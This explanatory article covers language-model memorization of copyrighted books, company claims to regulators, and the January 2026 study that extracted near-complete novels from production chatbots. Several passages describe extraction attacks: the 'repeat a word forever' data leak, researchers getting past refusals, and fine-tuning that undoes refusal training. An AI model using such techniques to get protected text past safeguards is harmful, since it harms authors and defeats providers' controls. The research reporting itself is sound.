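# Do Language Models Learn or Store Their Training Text? The Evidence After the 2026 Book Extractions

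## What do memorization, extraction and copying mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are services that run on such models. Companies train the models on enormous collections of text, which usually include books and news articles still in copyright. They often use these works without the owners' permission, and dozens of lawsuits have followed.

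Many of those suits raise the question of whether the finished model still holds the texts. AI companies have told regulators and courts that a model learns patterns and keeps no copies. That claim became harder to accept in January 2026, when Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted four books almost word for word from a version of Claude. The dispute is partly about facts like these and partly about terminology. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that courts, companies and scholars misunderstand one another because they mean different things by "memorization". Cooper, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the January 2026 study, and Grimmelmann, a law professor, propose definitions that clear up some of the argument. Understanding those definitions requires a rough picture of how a model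 works.

### Tokens, weights and training

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) gives the example of "hello, my friend", which might split into "he", "llo", "my", "fri" and "end". Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens, and all its input and output are sequences of tokens from that vocabulary.

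A neural network turns the model's input into its output. It consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model often used in research on memorization, has about 70 billion of them. When a computer runs text through the network, the weights determine the estimated probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the example "once upon a". After training on many fairy tales, a model might give "time" a probability of 95 per cent and spread the other 5 per cent over the rest of the vocabulary, including a little for "midnight" because Poe's "The Raven" begins "Once upon a midnight dreary".

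The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the network again. It can pick the most probable token every time, but more often it draws at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can lead to different outputs.

Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the first predictions are useless. The training program runs a passage through the network, checks the probability the network gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed, even during conversations with users.

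The companies are right that nothing in this procedure saves a text file. But the procedure adjusts the weights to better predict the next token of whatever passage is going through the network. If encoding the passage itself improves that prediction, the procedure moves the weights toward doing so as readily as toward learning grammar or general knowledge. A passage that occurs many times in the training data causes many such adjustments, and researchers find that models memorize duplicated text more.

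The Atlantic describes the finished model as "essentially a huge database of contexts" and the tokens most likely to follow them. That is a fair description of what goes in and what comes out, but it is misleading about the inside, because a network, unlike a database, has no entries to look up. As Cooper and Grimmelmann explain, any single weight may contribute to many predictions. There is no general method for finding the weights that encode a given sentence.

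### The probability of a passage

The next-token probabilities also give the probability of a whole passage. One multiplies them together:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token after the prompt, $x_2$ is the second, and so on. Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this product to measure how much 14 models had memorized from 200 books.

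The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, which is very high for ordinary prose, a 50-token passage has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent, and a 100-token passage about 0.003 per cent. At 50 per cent per token, the 50-token passage would come out about once in a quadrillion attempts. A model can reliably produce a long passage only if it gives nearly every correct token a probability close to 100 per cent.

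The opening of the first Harry Potter book shows what that looks like. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B nothing but the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model continued with "ursley, of number four, Privet Drive, were proud to say" and went on to complete the sentence correctly. Counting "ursley" as a single token for simplicity, the probability of that continuation begins like this:

$$P(\text{ursley} \mid \text{Mr. and Mrs. D}) \times P(\text{,} \mid \text{Mr. and Mrs. Dursley}) \times P(\text{of} \mid \text{Mr. and Mrs. Dursley,}) \times \cdots$$

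Many English surnames start with D, and a couple at number four could be proud, ashamed or on holiday. A model whose weights captured only general patterns of English would spread the probability over all these possibilities, and the product of a dozen such probabilities would be close to zero.

The researchers then let the model continue, to see how far it would get. Their script generated 50 tokens at a time and fed up to 3,000 tokens of the model's own output back in as the next prompt. It used beam search, a method that tracks several candidate continuations (eight in this case) and ends with the most probable, rather than drawing tokens at random. At the ends of chapters the model tended to output a marker meaning that the text was over, and the script replaced the marker with the next chapter heading. The rest of the text came from the model's output, and the result was a near-exact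 copy of the 304-page book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case, unrepresentative of most of the books they tested.

### Memorization, reconstruction, regurgitation, extraction

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. Reconstruction means getting the copy out by any means, whether by prompting, by analysing the weights directly or by a technique nobody has invented yet. Regurgitation is narrower and means that the model outputs a near-exact copy through ordinary text generation, whatever the user intended. Extraction means that the user was trying to get the copy and the model generated it.

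The Harry Potter run was extraction, since the researchers wanted the book. A chatbot that lists the fifty US states in alphabetical order may well be regurgitating a list from its training data, which is what users would want. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it showed that GPT-4, prompted with the beginnings of *Times* articles, would continue them nearly verbatim for hundreds of words. That output is regurgitation, but whether it is also extraction depends on the intent of the person typing the prompts, which can be hard to establish. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the complaint does not describe that intent.

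The definitions also distinguish memorization, which happens during training and is a property of the weights, from regurgitation and extraction, which happen later, when somebody uses the model. A model may therefore memorize a passage without ever outputting it, and a failed attempt to extract a passage does not prove that it is absent from the weights.

The definition excludes a good deal. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss AI-generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognizable, which may matter for copyright, but no such picture existed in the training data, so the model cannot have memorized it. The word "substantial" excludes stock phrases that anyone might write. Researchers commonly require a match of 50 tokens, roughly 25 words.

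Cooper and Grimmelmann deliberately leave open how close a "near-exact" copy must be. That seems right for a definition, but it means that any figure for how much a model has memorized depends partly on how someone chose to measure it. Many large studies count only perfect matches because those are easy to check, and the results can look odd. In one test, a model received the start of an encyclopedia-style entry on a sea snail, *Conus patae*. It reproduced the next two sentences perfectly but then gave the heading "Description" instead of "Distribution", so the attempt counted as a failure. A difference from the reference copy may not even be a mistake. One line in the Harry Potter output looked invented, but Cooper and colleagues found that it matched the wording of editions printed before 2004.

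### Learning with and without memorizing

Only some of what a model learns is memorized text. In the fairy-tale example, the high probability of "time" after "once upon a" comes from a great many stories, while the small probability of "midnight" comes largely from one poem. The training program produced both in the same way, by adjusting weights to make the next token more probable.

A pattern can be very general or very specific, so it does not help much to say that a model learns only "patterns". Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example that "widely" is followed by "regarded" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learns enough patterns of that sort has memorized the book. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat memorization as one end of a continuum of ways to learn, and they imagine a useless model at each extreme. One has random weights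 and no training data, and has memorized nothing. The other is a large image model trained on millions of copies of a single comic-book panel, which can reproduce the panel perfectly and do nothing else.

Real models fall in between, and the same model can memorize much more of one book than another. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data along with Harry Potter. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first paragraph of *Sandman Slim* and ran the same kind of script, the model produced a first-person story about a man back from Hell, which eventually began to repeat itself. They could identify nothing in it as copied from the book, but it named the hero James Stark and mentioned Mason Faim, another of the novel's characters. The model had evidently learned something about the novel, perhaps from the text and perhaps from reviews, without memorizing its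 sentences in any form that this method could recover. Most of the models in the study had not memorized most of the 200 books, by the study's measure.

A language model can both learn from a text and store it. Text gets into the model's weights only through training, so whatever the model has memorized it has also learned. A company that says its model learned from a book has therefore not denied that the model stores the book. Whether a model stores a particular text is a factual question about that model and that text.

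### The model and the system around it

People who use ChatGPT or Claude are using a system in which the model is one component. The system may screen prompts before they reach the model, and it may check the output against a list of protected works and block a match. It may also search the web, and a quotation copied from a page it has just fetched is not evidence of what the model's weights contain.

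Refusal training, which is further training after the main run that makes a model decline certain requests, is a borderline case. It changes the weights but doesn't necessarily remove what they already encode. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite an experiment from late 2023, in which a team led by Google DeepMind researchers told ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The chatbot did so for a while and then produced unrelated text, some of which matched web pages word for word. The team recovered more than ten thousand passages of training data for about $200. OpenAI soon made the trick harder to use, but the model had already memorized those passages, and the training that made it a well-behaved chatbot had only hidden them.

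So it matters which kind of model a study examines. Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the weights and run them without the developer's filters. Researchers can then compute the product formula directly by running the actual text of a book through the network and reading off the probability of each correct next token, without generating any text. Cooper and colleagues did this with versions of the models that simply continue a text, because a chatbot given "Mr. and Mrs. D" might ask what the user wants instead. A production model is one that a company sells as a service, and outsiders usually see only the text its system lets through. If such a model refuses to recite a novel, this may be because the weights don't contain it or because the safeguards are blocking it.

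In the technical sense, a "copy" is a near-exact duplicate of a text that some procedure can recover from the weights. The legal sense depends on the statute and the court, and it can be narrower or broader than the technical one. A court may decline to call the weights a copy even though researchers can recover a text from them. Under US law, however, a whole disk that holds a film is a "copy" of the film, while an engineer would say only that the disk contains a copy.

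## What have Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI said about storage?

Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI made their fullest statements on storage in late 2023, in responses to the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. The agency had opened a study of AI that August with a public notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), which drew thousands of responses. All four companies argued that training on copyrighted works can be lawful without a licence.

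Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI describe the inside of a model in similar but not identical words, so one company's statement is easily misattributed to all four. Together, their statements combine five claims that need different evidence: that the weights hold no copies, that models take patterns and not expression, that they learn as people do, that verbatim output is rare, and that safeguards prevent it.

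The companies acknowledge copying works to train their models. The News/Media Alliance (2023), a trade group for publishers, collected several of their admissions. Google wrote that if training needed no copies "there would be no copyright questions here". Anthropic wrote that its training process "makes copies of information" for statistical analysis, and OpenAI made a similar statement to the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2019. In a lawsuit brought by a group of authors, Meta (2025) defended its copying of entire books as reasonable.

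Companies keep the copies they make for training on their own machines and defend them as fair use. Whether the finished model also contains copies is a separate question, and it matters because companies duplicate and distribute models. In its May 2025 report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote that if the weights contain copies of works, anyone who copies the weights may be infringing too, even someone who had no part in the training.

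### No copies in the weights

OpenAI told the Office that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) quotes this sentence and the next, in which OpenAI describes models as "large strings of numbers" that software interprets. That description is true, but it also applies to e-books, which store text as numbers.

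Google made the most categorical denial of the four companies, saying "there is no copy of the training data", in any format, "present in the model itself". According to The Decoder's summary in *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*, Meta said that models do not store copyrighted data but learn patterns and relationships from it.

Anthropic (2023) was more careful, writing that Claude and similar models are "not designed to copy copyrightable subject matter directly into the model". This describes the design, and would be true even of a model that had memorized many books by accident. Anthropic then described what the model contains: "These parameters (i.e., unprotectable facts), not the content itself, compose the model." But in its next answer it conceded that memorization of "portions of the training data" is possible "in more limited circumstances",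 which is consistent with its description of the model only if memorized portions do not count as content.

It would be evidence against the claim if someone recovered a near-exact copy of a long text from a model without supplying that text. The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned in 2025 that if a model can generate such a copy from a prompt that did not contain the expression, the expression "must exist in some form in the model's weights". Google's sentence allows no exceptions, so a single extracted book would refute it, provided that "copy" has its technical sense.

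Google could reply that it meant something narrower. Its senior copyright counsel, Ramalho (2024), told delegates at *WIPO Conversations on AI*, a meeting at the UN's intellectual property agency, that a model is not "a database of works" and does not make "bitwise copies" of its training data. That narrower claim is correct, but it leaves open whether the model can reproduce an author's book.

*Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, tested this claim for only three of the four companies. It covered models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), but none from Meta. The evidence on Meta comes from its open-weight Llama models, including the Llama 3.1 70B run that reproduced the first Harry Potter book.

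### Patterns and not expression

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but does not protect facts or ideas. All four companies describe what a model takes from its training data as material that copyright does not protect. Google called models an "encapsulation" of "statistical facts", according to the U.S. Copyright Office, and Anthropic called the parameters themselves "unprotectable facts". Locus' *AI News* (2023) quotes OpenAI as writing that models learn "factual metadata and fundamental information" and Meta as writing of extracting "unprotectable facts and ideas".

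The Darth Vader pictures are a case where this claim can fail even though the first one holds, because copyright can cover a character.

For text, the evidence to look for is high probability on words that no general regularity of English would predict. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a neat small example from Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues. The linguist Noam Chomsky made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that a sentence can be grammatical and meaningless. Given "Colorless", Meta's Llama 3 assigned "green" a probability of 20 per cent, and it assigned each later word more than 90 per cent. Multiplying these together gives

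$$P(\text{green ideas sleep furiously} \mid \text{Colorless}) > 0.2 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.146$$

So the model would complete the sentence more than one time in seven. Knowledge of English cannot explain that, because Chomsky chose words that do not belong together. The sentence is short and famous, so the example does not show how much of an ordinary novel a model retains. But it does show that a "statistical relationship" between tokens can amount to a specific sentence that one person wrote.

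Ramalho offered a different version of the patterns claim, saying that a model learns from the whole collection rather than from any individual item, and that nobody can reliably trace an output to a specific piece of training data. The claim about tracing is probably right for most outputs, but an almost complete copy of a novel is not difficult to trace.

In the authors' lawsuit, Meta argued that it had used their books only for their "functional elements". The judge disagreed. According to the law firm Finnegan, the 2025 ruling held that even if a model learns only statistical relationships between words, "those relationships are the product of creative expression". Meta still won on fair use, but the reasoning is awkward for all four companies because the judge did not need to find a copy of the books in the model's weights to reject Meta's argument.

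### Learning as people do

According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued in its comment that a model shown many images labelled "cup" learns what makes something a cup, much as a child does, without building an internal database of the pictures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has gone further and defended a "right to learn" from books and articles "like a human can", as quoted in The Atlantic.

Anthropic compared training with how writers and artists work, where "existing works form the building blocks upon which others learn their craft". Meta mentioned a person "learning from a book" only to argue that extracting facts and ideas is lawful whether a person or a machine does it. One can accept that argument without believing that people and machines learn in the same way.

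The cup is a convenient example for OpenAI because there are millions of different pictures of cups, and retaining any one of them would do little to improve a model. But a famous novel is a single text that may appear many times in the training data.

Retention that no human reader shows after similar exposure would count against the factual part of the comparison, as would a difference in mechanism large enough to make the word "learn" misleading. Such evidence would not settle whether machines should have a right to learn, which is a policy question. The comparison also doesn't support the first claim, because people memorize too, and an actor who has learned a part can usually recite it.

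### Verbatim output is rare

OpenAI conceded in its reply comments to the Office that models can "on rare occasions" memorize training data and output a verbatim excerpt, and called this "a bug, not a feature". The Atlantic quotes a later statement in which OpenAI calls regurgitation "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". Google similarly considered infringement possible but unlikely.

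A claim that memorization is rare could refer to the share of the training data that is memorized in the weights, or to the share of ordinary conversations in which a model outputs memorized text. These rates are quite different, so a company could be right that models rarely output memorized text in ordinary conversations but badly wrong about how much of the training data is memorized.

Meta cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in which one model had memorized about one per cent of its training data. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that the paper's finding was "at least" one per cent, and that the dataset contained more than 200 million documents, so even that share "may not be trivial".

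There are other reasons not to rely on this number. It comes from GPT-J 6B, which has about 6 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B has nearly twelve times as many, and the Office lists the number of parameters among the factors that influence memorization. The number is also an average, so it doesn't show how much memorization varies between works. A model could memorize one per cent of its training data overall and still hold nearly all of Harry Potter.

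Extraction experiments are strong evidence about what the weights contain but weak evidence about how often ordinary users see copied text, because the researchers are trying to get copies out. OpenAI argued similarly in court against the *New York Times*, saying that normal people do not prompt its products that way. Testing that claim properly would take a large sample of everyday conversations, which the companies have but outsiders mostly lack. *The Atlantic* mentions one study in which, on average, 8 to 15 per cent of the text that models generated also appeared word for word on the web. Such a figure depends heavily on how short a match the researchers count, and it can include stock phrases and legitimate quotations.

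None of the researchers The Atlantic interviewed thought memorization was unusual or that anyone could eradicate it, though the word "bug" implies that engineers can fix it. The Copyright Office said some memorization may even be useful.

### Safeguards prevent it

OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that it had trained ChatGPT to recognize and decline certain prompts that seem aimed at reproducing large parts of protected works. Anthropic listed more measures: removing duplicates from the training data, filtering outputs, forbidding infringement in its terms of service and closing the accounts of repeat infringers. According to the Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta trained its models further to keep them from memorizing and outputting more than a certain amount of text. Liu and colleagues observed that Google's Gemini can cut off a response and return a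 "recitation" notice with the book's title.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces how much a model memorizes, while refusals and output filters change only what the user sees. A company that filters outputs is not admitting that its model stores training text, but it cannot cite the filter's success as evidence that the weights contain none.

Anthropic acknowledged that "determined parties" could evade its safeguards and create infringing outputs with Claude. A copy obtained with a plain request would therefore be far more damaging to Anthropic than one obtained after thousands of attempts. In the January 2026 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with a direct instruction to continue a book, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their refusals.

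Meta is in a weaker position here than the other three. Meta (2024) told the Copyright Office that people had downloaded its Llama 3 models more than 1.2 million times within a week of release. Meta cannot filter what those copies output. The release also included versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so users could avoid the effects of that training without having to defeat it. The training may not remove much memorized text anyway. Liu and colleagues found that in a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, it had hidden memorized books, and a further round of training made most of them recoverable again.

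This claim matters a good deal to OpenAI because of what the company told the Copyright Office. In its *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), OpenAI explained why it signs agreements with publishers. It wrote that some uses "would exceed fair use" and gave the example of displaying long excerpts from a work in answer to a user's query. By that account, ChatGPT would exceed fair use if a safeguard failed and it output a chapter of a novel that OpenAI had not licensed.

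### The wording since 2023

Google's position hardly changed between its 2023 comment and the 2024 meeting, where Ramalho said that "there are no copies of training data in the model". The comment had made the same statement in the singular.

OpenAI's emphasis shifted from what its models store to what they are meant to output. In a March 2025 proposal to the US government, covered in MacRumors' *OpenAI Calls on U.S. Government to Let It Freely Use Copyrighted Material* (2025), the company defended the "ability to learn" of American models and described them as "trained not to replicate works for consumption by the public". A model that had memorized many books could still fit that description if it didn't reproduce them for the public. OpenAI had not dropped its older claim, though. It denied storage again in a German lawsuit over song lyrics, and a Munich court ruled against it.

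In court in 2025, Meta mostly argued fair use. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over lyrics, and in January 2025 it agreed to a court order requiring it to maintain its guardrails against infringing output. Neither company had to retract anything it had said.

The change may reflect the different questions the companies were answering. A regulator had asked how their models work, while judges were asking whether the copying was fair. Still, a claim about outputs is safer than Google's unqualified statement of 2023, because recovering a book from a model does not outright refute a claim about outputs. All of the AI companies named in The Atlantic's January 2026 article on the book extractions declined its interview requests.

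## What did the January 2026 study do and find?

Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduced the first Harry Potter book, is an open-weight model and was run without safeguards. The companies' assurances, however, mostly concern production models. Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang, computer scientists at Stanford and Yale, therefore tested whether they could extract whole books from those too, in *Extracting books from production language models*.

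It was not obvious that researchers could extract books from production models. Refusals and filters might block the text, and outsiders cannot see these models' token probabilities or run beam search on them. The researchers could only send text and read the replies.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 from mid-August to mid-September 2025. They kept the window short because providers keep changing their systems, which also makes such results hard to reproduce later.

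### The books and the procedure

The researchers tried to extract thirteen books. Eleven are in copyright in the United States: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and *The Duchess War*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. The team took its reference texts from Books3, a collection of pirated books that has circulated since 2020.

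The books were far from a random sample. AI companies do not publish full lists of their training data, so the researchers had to guess which books the models had memorized, and they mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* that the amount open-weight models memorize varies enormously from one book to another. Choosing books that one model had memorized is a sensible way to look for memorization in other models, but those books are a poor guide to the average book.

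In the first of two stages, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a book's opening sentence or two and asked for the rest. A model passed if its reply reproduced at least 60 per cent of the withheld text in one unbroken run of words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused, so the researchers circumvented their safeguards.

If the model passed, the researchers repeatedly asked it to continue, hundreds of times in many runs and 1,000 times in one. They supplied no text from the book after the opening words, whereas the script in the Llama run had inserted the chapter headings. A run ended when the model refused, when it wrote something like "THE END", or when the researchers had made a preset number of requests. With Grok 3, an error on the provider's server sometimes ended the run early.

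### Near-verbatim recall, step by step

At the end of a run, the researchers compared the long text it produced with the real book, using a measure they called near-verbatim recall. The measure joins up passages that differ only slightly from the book, so that one changed comma in 80,000 words doesn't count as failure. It then discards everything short, because any two English novels share plenty of short phrases.

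Before comparing the texts, a program removes superficial differences, such as those in capitalization and quotation mark style. It then finds the longest run of words that appears in both the book and the output. It repeats the search in the text before and after that run, and so on, until it has an ordered list of matching blocks. Each stretch of the book can match only once, so a passage that the model repeats is counted only once. The program may miss a passage that appears in the wrong order.

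A trivial difference in the middle of a passage splits it into two blocks, so the program next merges neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is no more than two unmatched words in each text and the two gaps are nearly equal in length. It then drops any block shorter than 20 words. In a second round, it merges blocks across gaps of up to ten words, again only if the gaps are similar in length, and drops any block shorter than 100 words.

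Finally, the program adds up the matched words in the blocks that are left and divides by the length of the book:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matched words in blocks of at least 100 words}}{\text{words in the whole book}}$$

GPT-4.1, for example, produced about 3,200 matching words from the first Harry Potter book, which is about 80,000 words long:

$$\frac{3{,}200}{80{,}000} = 0.04 = 4\%$$

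The researchers illustrate the merging with a passage of *Frankenstein* that Claude reproduced. Small differences in formatting had split it into six blocks. Without merging, the program would have discarded the shortest. The passage is 150 words long in the book, but the merged block counts as 141 because the program excludes the nine words in the gaps. In a stretch of Gemini's output for *The Da Vinci Code*, the matches were short and scattered, so the program discarded all of them.

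The 100-word threshold is strict. The usual one is 50 tokens, or about 38 words by the study's estimate. A model could reproduce dozens of separate 90-word passages from a novel and still score zero. The team tried several looser versions and judged some of them reasonable too, but kept the strictest one that still recognized long passages despite changes in punctuation. The scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

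Near-verbatim recall also excludes imitation, however close. Near the start of *A Game of Thrones*, a tall, gaunt figure with milk-pale flesh comes out of a dark wood. In GPT-4.1's version, the figure is also tall and gaunt but has bone-pale armour and glowing blue eyes. This retells George R.R. Martin's scene in different sentences, so it doesn't add to the score. All four models produced a good deal of text like this, with the books' plots, themes and character names. The researchers did not try to measure how much, but they note that it may matter legally, since copyright covers more than near-exact copying.

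### The first Harry Potter book

The best-known results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For each model, the table shows the near-verbatim recall, the longest near-verbatim passage, and the number and cost of the requests to continue.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Requests to continue | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | 119.97 |
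| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | 2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | 8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | 1.37 |

Gemini's longest passage would fill more than thirty pages of the 304-page book. In the 2023 experiment that asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, the longest exact match was a little over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words. Even GPT-4.1's longest passage is about that length, though its match allows for small differences.

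GPT-4.1's low score of 4 per cent mostly reflects where the run stopped. At the end of the first chapter, the model output a message that the chapter was over and refused to continue. By then it had generated 4,315 words, of which 3,182 (74 per cent) matched the book, compared with 79 per cent for Grok 3 and 80 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the other books too, any text the team extracted from GPT-4.1 in its main runs came from the first chapter. Separate runs that started afresh at each chapter recovered more.

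The figures in the table come from the abstract and project page of *Extracting books from production language models*. A table in the appendix gives slightly lower figures (92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 per cent) for what should be the same runs, and the paper does not explain the difference. The team may have used two versions of the reference text, because a book length of about 79,350 words, instead of the 82,382 listed in the appendix, would produce the abstract's figures for every model except Grok 3. The appendix also lists 226 matching words from *A Game of Thrones* for GPT-4.1, while the main text reports none. These discrepancies are small and do not change the main findings.

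The costs are approximate and leave out the first stage, which was cheap. Claude was expensive largely because every new request included the accumulated text. Over the whole run, it processed about 29 million input tokens to produce about 118,000 output tokens. The low price for Gemini covers only the run that the team reported. Trying different settings on the same book brought the total to about 171 dollars.

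Extraction is not a practical way to get a free novel, and the paper quotes a remark from the earlier work on open-weight models that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". But the cost of extraction doesn't affect whether a model could produce the text, and with Gemini and Grok the researchers extracted most of a novel for less than the price of a paperback.

### The other books

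Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of four books: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The study reports a figure above 94 per cent for each, although its appendix puts *Harry Potter* slightly below that. Two of the four books are in copyright.

The extracted copies were not exact. Claude's output for *The Great Gatsby* contains 97.5 per cent of the novel, but it repeats long passages and is about 4,000 words longer than the book. The researchers published the full output for the two public-domain titles, with every difference from the original marked, so anyone can check how close it is. They did not publish their long extracts from books in copyright.

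The results for all the books vary much more than those four suggest. The next table gives near-verbatim recall in per cent, calculated from the word counts in the appendix, so the Harry Potter row differs from the figures above.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | no second stage |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
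| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 3.9 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
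| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | failed first stage |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | failed first stage |
| *The Duchess War* | failed first stage | failed first stage | failed first stage | failed first stage |

Of the 45 runs that reached the second stage, 34 recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. The median was 2 per cent, and in five runs the program found no passage long enough to count. Eight of the eleven runs above 10 per cent were Claude's. Gemini passed 10 per cent only with the first Harry Potter book, and Grok only with that book and *The Great Gatsby*. So for those two models the famous result is an outlier, even among books the researchers had picked because they expected the models to have memorized them.

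None of the four models continued the opening of *The Duchess War*, a historical romance by Courtney Milan, closely enough to pass the first stage. The researchers therefore didn't try to extract more of it, and there is no recall figure. The same thing happened with a novel from July 2025, which they included as a control because it was too new for the models to have trained on it. They also extracted little of *The Da Vinci Code*, although it is one of the best-selling novels of the century. The most they got from any model was 0.8 per cent, or 1,081 words, from Claude.

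A small percentage of a long novel can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* comes to about 3,700 words. Outside the first Harry Potter book, Claude's longest passages included 8,835 words of *The Hobbit* and 8,732 of *Frankenstein*.

Models also scored low on near-verbatim recall for different reasons: some outputs followed the book but ended early, while another ran long without reproducing it. Gemini produced only 5,721 words for *The Hobbit*, but 4,921 of them matched the book. Grok reproduced the text of *1984* until the twenty-fourth request, when it declined and offered to continue the story in a way that would respect the original. For *A Game of Thrones*, Grok generated about 251,000 words, nearly the length of the novel, but almost none of it was Martin's text.

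### What the numbers can support

The researchers strongly warn against using their results to rank the models. They adjusted the settings for each model separately to extract as much text as possible, and they circumvented the safeguards of two models but not those of the other two, Gemini and Grok. Doing so might have changed Gemini's and Grok's scores. The researchers extracted the most text from Claude, but that doesn't establish that it has memorized more than the others. Finding that out would take a much larger study under equal conditions.

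Most of the figures come from a single run, and where the team had several runs, it generally reported the best. This is reasonable for testing whether extraction is possible, since one success is enough, but not for estimating how often it happens. The Decoder's headline, *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*, is accurate because of the words "up to", but the rest of the headline credits "leading AI models" with a figure that one model reached in one run.

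Part of the gap between *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the rest of Gemini's results may come from how the team chose its settings. For Gemini, the team tried different settings on that book, kept the ones that recovered the most text, and applied them to the other titles. Other settings recovered more of some of those titles, including *The Great Gatsby*.

Every figure in the study is also at best a lower limit on what a model has memorized. The researchers usually started the extraction only once, from the opening of the book. In most cases the model reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then diverged from the text. The figures don't count text it might have produced from a later starting point.

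The team ran its main experiments through the interfaces that companies provide for software developers. In a preliminary test on the ordinary ChatGPT website, it extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which it could not do reliably through the developer interface. The researchers suspect that the services most customers use may leak more text than the study's figures show, but they did not test this systematically.

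The study shows that production models, even with their safeguards, could output long stretches of novels still in copyright, and that Claude could output nearly all of two of them. It does not show how much of an average book these models can reproduce. Lemley and Cooper (2026) make a similarly limited claim in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, writing that extraction works for some copyrighted works and some models.

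### Disclosure and later tests

The researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI of their finding on 9 September 2025 and promised to wait 90 days before publishing, to give the companies time to respond. Security researchers handle software flaws in much the same way. According to *Extracting books from production language models*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged receiving the notice.

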